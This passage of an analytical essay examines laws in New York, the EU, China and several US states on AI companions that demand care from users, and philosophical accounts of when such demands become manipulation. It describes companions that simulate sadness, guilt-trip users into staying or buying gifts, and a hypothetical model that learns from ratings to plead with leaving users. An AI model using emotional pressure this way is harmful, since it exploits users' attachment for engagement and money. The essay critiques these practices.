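New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, requires companies to detect users in crisis and refer them to help, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. It does not restrict the effort that companions can demand of users. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for minors from 1 January 2027, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

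The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans much of what makes a companion seem like a person with needs, though it does not mention gifts, purchases or daily return. A companion may not suggest to a minor that it is alive or "experiences human emotions", imply that it has a personal relationship with them, or make "emotional appeals". It also may not draw on personal matters that the minor told it more than 12 hours earlier. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, which makes the users feel guilty and stay longer.

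This approach could cover care routines that Washington's list omits. A talking AI pet that complains of hunger suggests that it is alive, which may be enough to break the law. The original Tamagotchi made harsher demands but would be exempt because it contains no generative AI.

New York's rules also protect adults whose age has not been verified, because a company may offer the prohibited features only after it has used an approved method to confirm that the user is not a minor. California gives companies a similar choice between determining users' ages and applying most of the child protections to everyone.

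### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects people of all ages. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and may accumulate over time.

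A single request for a €5 outfit would almost certainly fall short of this threshold, but a year of such requests that led a lonely pensioner to spend their savings might meet it. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, describe a children's game that uses AI to create personalised, unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play. This design is close to what California's abandoned clause would have restricted, but in Europe the harm must also be significant.

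Older EU consumer law sometimes sets a lower bar for banning a practice. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also prohibits traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. Legislators therefore recognised sales pitches based on pity long before AI companions existed, but this rule concerns pleas about a trader's livelihood, which differ from a companion's claim that it will be lonely.

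The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design, and scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act does not yet impose any duties.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on human-like AI, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would forbid companies from making user dependence a design goal or using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also require companies to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. These provisions would protect adults as well as children. But to judge how dependent someone is, a company would have to monitor their feelings closely, and it could use the same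 information to keep them talking.

### One message under several laws

Suppose an AI companion tells a user that it will be sad unless they come back every day and buy it a gift. The user is either a 15-year-old whose age the company knows or an adult whose age the company has checked.

| Law | 15-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No rule against the message | No rule against the message |
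| Washington, from January 2027 | Breaks the rules on return and gifts | No engagement rule applies |
| New York, from January 2027 | Breaks the rules on emotions and emotional appeals | No rule against the message |
| California, SB 1119, from July 2027 | Breaks the rules on return, gifts and claimed emotion | No rule against the message |
| EU AI Act | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely |
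| EU consumer law | The request to buy may be unlawful in itself | Depends on whether it would distort an average consumer's decision |
| China's 2025 draft | Possibly an emotional trap | Possibly an emotional trap |

In Washington and California, the company breaks the law only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the message. Washington's rule on simulated distress would apply only if the 15-year-old had just tried to leave or cut down on using the companion.

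If the company replaced the message with a button that reads "Day 6: buy a gift to keep your streak", the user would still have to return every day and pay, but the companion would express no sadness and the wording would not mention the relationship. The button would probably comply with California, Washington and New York's laws for minors, although New York's attorney general can add to the list of prohibited features that simulate companionship. These states mainly regulate what a companion says about its feelings and its relationship with the user, and only incidentally how much work it demands. States that restrict points and rewards are more likely to cover the button.

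### Enforcement so far

The new rules in Washington and New York, and those in SB 1119, have not taken effect, so nobody has tested them yet. According to Mondaq, users in Washington will be able to sue for their losses, and a court may award up to three times the actual damages, with the increase capped at $25,000. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

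The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. The FTC does not accuse companies of breaking the law in this kind of inquiry, but the inquiry can lead to cases later.

Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Because these laws also cover adults, they could become the main protection for adults whose companions pressure them to spend money. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 over its use of personal data and lack of age checks. The case did not concern engagement features such as levels or gifts.

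### Objections and replies

Critics argue that the laws are vague. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asked for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. "Excessive praise", one of the techniques on Washington's list, is hard to measure, and even the researchers who audited five companion apps disagreed about whether locking features behind levels was a dark pattern. The rule on gifts is clearer, since an investigator can read a message and check the reason it gives for buying. Regulators can also fill in details, and Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for that state's law in August 2026. Legislators who took the foundation's advice literally might regulate reward schedules and streaks, because these are easier to define than loneliness.

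The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to California's abandoned clause on free-speech grounds. It argued that the clause would face strict scrutiny, a test under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what all users, especially adults, could experience.

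The newer laws may not survive a court challenge, even though supporters can argue that they are narrower because they protect minors. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, and in September 2025 court orders were blocking two of the state's laws on children's online safety. A court might also treat the timing of a coin reward as a product feature but a companion saying "I'll be sad" as speech. The rules that states have adopted on claimed emotions may then be harder to defend than the clause on rewards that California dropped.

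Others argue that the laws will deprive minors of useful tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objects that the state's definitions include educational and general-purpose chatbots. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a stricter Californian bill in 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). In a statement from the New York State Senate, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's law, replies that companions have led to tragic outcomes for young users. The law allows a chatbot to explain fractions, but a tutor that remembered from the previous week that fractions made a pupil anxious could break the 12-hour rule.

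The opposite complaint is that the laws protect too few people. Chen and Hiniker's participants were adults when their companions demanded reassurance, and De Freitas suspects that bereaved older people are especially vulnerable. The engagement rules in Washington, California and New York don't protect adults once a company has checked their ages. The usual reply is that adults may choose a jealous or needy companion. New York will require them to prove their age first, though companies must offer at least one method that keeps them anonymous or does not require government identification.

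## Where a demand for effort becomes manipulation

Even where these laws apply, adults can choose a companion that begs, sulks or sets them chores. Whether the company that sells it treats them fairly is a moral question. Critics usually call such products manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so the same companion can be manipulative on one account but not another.

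### Hidden influence, induced mistakes and indifference

Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. A host can persuade a guest not to leave a party early by pointing out that the band is about to start, or coerce them into staying by taking their car keys. Either way, the guest knows what the host is doing.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Manipulation can cost people money, but the deeper harm, in their view, is to autonomy, because people act on someone else's reasons without knowing it.

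An influence can be open even if people do not understand the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may know nothing about how disgust affects decisions, but they know roughly who put the picture there and why. If the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden. By this standard, the Tamagotchi's beeping is open. A companion's "I missed you" is harder to classify, because a user may take it as affection when the company added it to increase daily use.

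The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the mistake it is meant to produce. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which criticises his account but calls it the most influential, sums it up as trying to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as norms of belief, desire or emotion. These norms are that beliefs should be true, desires should be for things one has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. A designer who makes users feel guilty about going to bed, knowing that going to bed hurts nobody, is trying to produce an emotion that does not fit.

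Not all manipulation relies on this kind of trickery. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle accepts that some of it works by pressure, and argues that pressure and trickery are versions of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists several tactics that will be familiar to users of needy companions, including guilt trips, nagging, and emotional blackmail, in which someone threatens to sulk or withdraw their friendship unless they get their way.

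Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that people can manipulate others openly. In an example he borrows, Janice plans a holiday in New York City, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Those who hold that manipulation must be hidden reply that if Janice could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she just gave in to a bad reason.

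Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he switches to the word "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care. They are indifferent to whether their method shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. Janice's father would be persuading her if he described the dangers of New York so that she could weigh them, but manipulating her if he talked about his fear only because guilt always works on her.

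The example is also a problem for Noggle's account, because the father believes that Janice ought to feel guilty and so is not trying to produce anything he regards as a mistake. For the same reason, the account would excuse a developer who sincerely believed that a chatbot suffered whenever its user logged off.

### Counting the cost to users

These three accounts concern how an influence works or why someone uses it. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) also consider the harm it causes. They compared 19 definitions of dark patterns and found that ten mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user. Rauh and colleagues took their welfare-based definition from this paper and applied it to companion apps. Under that definition, the designer gains at the user's expense.

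Manipulative designs can cause users to lose money or privacy, or to spend time, energy and attention needlessly. Mathur and colleagues found that researchers had rarely given this last harm as an explicit reason for concern, although it is the most relevant to effort demands. One earlier list of dark patterns in mobile apps included designs that leave people feeling they have wasted their time, and designs that make them use software "out of social obligation". Both descriptions would fit a digital pet whose owner resents feeding it at midnight.

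It is hard to decide what to compare a user's loss with. An owner who spends 20 minutes a day on a digital pet loses 20 minutes compared with having a pet that feeds itself, but perhaps nothing compared with watching television. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are unstable and hard to measure, and that all marketing shapes them to some extent. They also describe an approach based on autonomy, in which an interface is objectionable if it leads users to make choices they would not otherwise have made. This test avoids weighing losses against benefits, but designs that lead people to better choices also fail it.

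### Why a company may ask for care

Many people want products that demand effort, such as crosswords, and don't consider them manipulative for withholding the answers. Some game researchers have classed "grinding", the repetitive tasks in some video games, as a dark pattern, which they describe as a design that players probably haven't consented to. But Mathur and colleagues point out that grinding requires players to keep playing, so it depends on their continuing consent.

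Being needed can also be good for people. Even Muldoon and Parke (2025), who fiercely criticize the companion industry in *Cruel companionship*, write that giving to others and serving them can provide a profound sense of purpose. Bonds between people often grow through care, even when the care is unequal. Parents do far more for a baby than the baby does for them, and few people think less of the relationship for that.

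Some critics also object that companions require too little effort from their users. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) worry that an assistant that always agrees gives its users no reason to question themselves, and that people used to such easy company may expect the same from friends and family. This suggests that a companion that sometimes makes demands might be better for its user than one that never does. Those demands would have to differ from what the user wants, however. Needing to be fed at set times would not be enough, because a digital pet's settings determine how difficult it is, whereas a person can refuse to compromise for reasons of their own.

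People already accept duties of care towards things that cannot suffer. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person without claiming that it was conscious. Local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor that has shaped their lives for generations, and themselves as its guardians. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask whether a family might come to feel the same way about an AI that was trained on a dead matriarch's diaries, messages and videos and had advised them for decades.

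The comparison supports care that grows out of a long history much better than it supports care for the strangers in crisis on Friend's website. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that companies can exploit people through companions designed to build emotional bonds.

### Why asking for care may exploit people

Muldoon and Parke's main argument is that lonely people use companions to feel better, but companies earn more when people keep using them. They call this conflict the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". If a companion helped someone make friends and that person then deleted the app, the user would be better off but the company would lose a customer.

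An investment firm estimated in 2024 that companion apps earn about $0.03 from subscriptions for each hour of use, and that advertising could increase this fivefold. A user who spends 20 hours with a companion therefore brings in about 60 cents, or $3 with advertising. Because each hour earns so little, companies have a strong incentive to keep people using their apps for as many hours as possible.

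They call the result "cruel companionship", after the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people cling to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. The company holds nearly all the power because it can change the companion's personality or add new charges whenever it likes. It can also charge for closeness. Some users had to pay to hear an audio message that the companion said felt "a bit intimate" to send.

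An AI companion that demands care has no needs, so looking after it does nothing for anyone else. Someone who visits a lonely neighbour gets a sense of purpose from actually making the neighbour less lonely. Someone who comforts a chatbot may feel just as useful without having helped anyone. This matters less if the user wanted a pleasant routine, which the companion does provide, than if they wanted to help somebody.

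Muldoon and Parke offer a theory rather than new data on users, and they accept that the harms do not affect everyone. Their argument applies more clearly to easy companions than to demanding ones, because they criticise companies for removing friction and making characters agreeable, which is the opposite of asking users to feed, train or placate a character.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment offers some support for the paradox, because some participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. One would expect a company that cares about hours of use and not about welfare to make a product that people use more and enjoy less. But the chatbots did not detectably harm participants' emotional or social health, and they did not ask anyone to care for them, so the experiment cannot settle whether demands for care make people worse off.

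Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google when they published their paper, approach the question through four values that make human relationships appropriate: benefit, flourishing (the chance to develop as a person), autonomy and care. Demands that begin after a bond has formed are hardest to reconcile with autonomy. Consent is valid only if a person is capable of giving it, gives it voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. A new user who accepts an app's terms may meet all three conditions. If the same user can't bear the thought of losing the companion a year later, they are much less free to refuse when it asks for a gift.

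People can become emotionally dependent on each other too, but a friend who pleaded every night would eventually face anger or lose the friendship. An AI companion has no feelings to hurt, so the user's disappointment does not restrain it.

Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers not deliberately create emotional dependence, for example with messages that make users believe the AI missed them. They suggest that developers learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with a certain distance. Under their value of care, if people come to rely on an assistant for something they need, its developer should also take steps to protect them before withdrawing it. This seems especially fair where the company has asked users to care for a character, because a company that has told users for years that the character depends on them can hardly treat it as an ordinary product when it closes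 the servers.

### Four questions about a demand

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any product that demands effort.

*Is the need misrepresented?* All the needs of a digital companion are invented, but they can be presented honestly. Most children who feed a Tamagotchi know that its hunger is part of a game. A need is misrepresented if the product leads users to believe that they are preventing real suffering. A notice that the companion is an AI does not fully solve this, because users may know that a character feels nothing and still react as if it did. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. Some designs encourage this reaction. Rauh and colleagues observe that Replika's diary adds to the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed.

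One way to tell whom a demand for effort serves is to imagine the product without it. A Tamagotchi that needed no care would hardly be a toy. If Replika stopped awarding points for conversation, its users could still have the conversation, but the company would lose one way of bringing them back.

To judge whether a demand for effort is manipulative, it is better to ask whether users who understood the influence would want it to continue than whether it would still work on them. Some influences keep working after people have stopped welcoming them. Someone may know exactly how streaks work and still open an app at five to midnight to save one. Suppose small print under a companion's plea read, "We show this message because it keeps people in the app." If users would then feel tricked, the message did not give them a reason they accept.

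One test is whether the user can stop without penalty. Leaving any relationship can hurt, so a company is not necessarily to blame for its customers' grief. A penalty is a burden that the company could remove without spoiling the product. This can be hard to judge, as with the Tamagotchi's missing off switch, which looks like a penalty but which Bandai treats as part of the product.

The table applies the questions to five cases. The answers are judgements based on the evidence about each product, and users could reasonably give different ones.

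| Case | Invented or misrepresented need | Whom the effort serves | Survives an explanation | Stopping without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamagotchi | Invented, within an open game | Mainly the owner | Yes, since Bandai advertises the work | No, the pet dies or leaves |
| Vincent, the needy research chatbot | Invented, with an elaborate story | The researchers and perhaps the user | Probably | Probably |
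| Finch, the self-care bird | Invented, within an open game | Mainly the user | Yes | Yes, apart from leaving the bird and its belongings |
| Relationship levels | No need, but the level presents use as closeness | Mainly the company | Partly | No, the user gives up levels and purchases |
| Pleading companion | Misrepresented, if it claims real distress | Mainly the company | Often not | No, the user faces guilt and further pleas |

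None of the questions is enough alone to show that a demand is manipulative. Vincent's invented need was more elaborate than those of most commercial companions, but its creators hoped to help users and were not selling anything. The Tamagotchi has the harshest penalty of the five, but buyers who understand the game accept it in advance. A young child may not understand the game, which is one reason the same toy can be fair to an adult and unfair to a six-year-old.

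The pleading companion is the worst case because it misrepresents a need, benefits the company, and penalizes the user for leaving. It is made worse by the fact that the pleading may begin only once the user is attached, whereas someone who buys a Tamagotchi learns about the work before becoming fond of the pet.

### Where the accounts disagree

The philosophical accounts differ most clearly over users who suspect that a plea is a tactic. The woman with the doubting companion felt responsible for him even though she suspected that the platform sent his messages to keep her chatting. If manipulation has to be hidden, those messages may not have manipulated her. On Noggle's account, they did if the company meant to make her feel a responsibility it knew was misplaced. On Klenk's account, they did if the company used them because they worked, without caring whether they gave her a good reason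 to reply.

The accounts of Noggle and Klenk fit this case better. She still felt the pressure despite her suspicion, and it would be odd if a company could make a guilt trip acceptable by making it obvious. Openness still matters because it gives people a chance to resist. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, a teasing hint worked better than an open plea. The hidden-influence account therefore covers the more effective tactic, but it leaves out the open plea, which is more offensive.

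The accounts divide differently over relationship levels. Uber has encouraged drivers to stay on the road with messages about earnings goals, even though the goals may mean little in themselves. Defenders of the hidden-influence account do not consider this manipulative, because drivers can see what the messages are for. They would consider it manipulative if Uber secretly matched the goals to drivers' unpaid bills. By the same reasoning, a system of levels is not manipulative if users can see what it is for, but it would be if it secretly singled out lonely users and offered them an easy way to reach the next level late at night.

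If influence is manipulative when the designer is indifferent to users' reasons, ordinary levels look worse. A designer who chooses them to increase daily use has not considered whether users have any reason to come back every day. But this test may count too many designs as manipulative. Finch also motivates people without showing them a reason, since it uses a cute bird to get them to tidy the kitchen. The best reply is that Finch's users already have a reason and choose the bird to help them act on it. They are using the influence on themselves, much as someone might put an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom.

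Replika's levels could be defended in the same way if users had decided to talk to their companion every day and wanted help keeping it up, as some lonely people may. For most users, though, the app sets the goal and pressures them to meet it. This makes levels a milder wrong than pleading, and in many cases just a way of making it harder to leave. The welfare-based definition would count them as a dark pattern only if they left users worse off, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

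### If effort justification does not work

A product manager might read that people come to value what they have worked for, and add tedious chores to a companion so that users will convince themselves that they love it. The evidence for effort justification is weak enough that the plan may well fail. If users do the chores, feel no fonder of the companion and eventually leave, it is not obvious whether the company has wronged them.

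On the hidden-influence account, manipulation requires success, so the company has not manipulated anyone. But the account's defenders also call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. Awkwardly, each failed replication makes it less reasonable to expect the chores to work, so the practice becomes less manipulative even though the company's plan has not changed.

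Noggle's account, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, concerns the attempt, and Klenk's concerns how someone chooses a method. Neither requires the method to work, which seems right for judging the company. A fraudster whose emails fool nobody has still treated the recipients as targets, even though they lost no money. The users of the tedious companion are worse off in one respect, because they did the chores without gaining a companion they loved.

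A demand for effort can be manipulative even if effort justification is not real, because a company can also exploit sympathy, curiosity or fear of losing a streak. Some of these effects have better evidence than effort justification does. But critics who claim that a company makes people love its product by making them work need evidence that the work has this effect. Without it, they can still accuse the company of trying to create that attachment, or of wasting people's time.

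Even if effort justification were real, it would not be enough to prove manipulation. A student might come to love Latin partly because it took five miserable years to learn. The teacher has not manipulated the student if the course required the work and the student knew about it beforehand. The product manager's case is different because the chores have no purpose other than to deepen attachment.

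### If nobody intended the plea

ChatGPT told a tired student that he might stop talking to it once his life improved, but probably nobody at OpenAI had planned the message. The hidden-influence account requires someone to intend the influence, so on that account the message was not manipulation, however much it affected him. Researchers who study dark patterns also disagree about whether intent is necessary. Eight of the 19 definitions that Mathur and colleagues compared require the designer to act on purpose, but Rauh and colleagues' definition does not.

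Influence can be neither planned nor accidental. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes that the important category is influence that is not accidental, including that of recommender systems and generative AI. Suppose a company trains a model on users' ratings, and people give slightly higher ratings to replies that sound hurt when they leave. After enough training, the model pleads with users to stay. No employee wrote the plea or wanted it. Training produced it because users rated such replies higher, and no one checked whether it gave them a good reason to stay. This is very close to what Klenk means by indifference.

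Manzini and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They note that people respond to humanlike behaviour largely without choosing to, so users can become dependent on an assistant even if its developers never meant them to. They therefore recommend that developers test for emotional dependence and reduce the risk, whatever they intended.

Intent still affects how much blame a company deserves. Friend's founder chose to open conversations with a crisis, so he is more responsible for the effect than a developer whose model learned to do this from novels. That developer may be surprised the first time the model pleads with a user. But once users have complained, or researchers have published an audit in which one app produced no manipulative farewells, the company knows about the behaviour and has reason to think it can be avoided. If it then leaves the pleading in because people stay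 longer, it has chosen that behaviour, even if nobody wrote the words.
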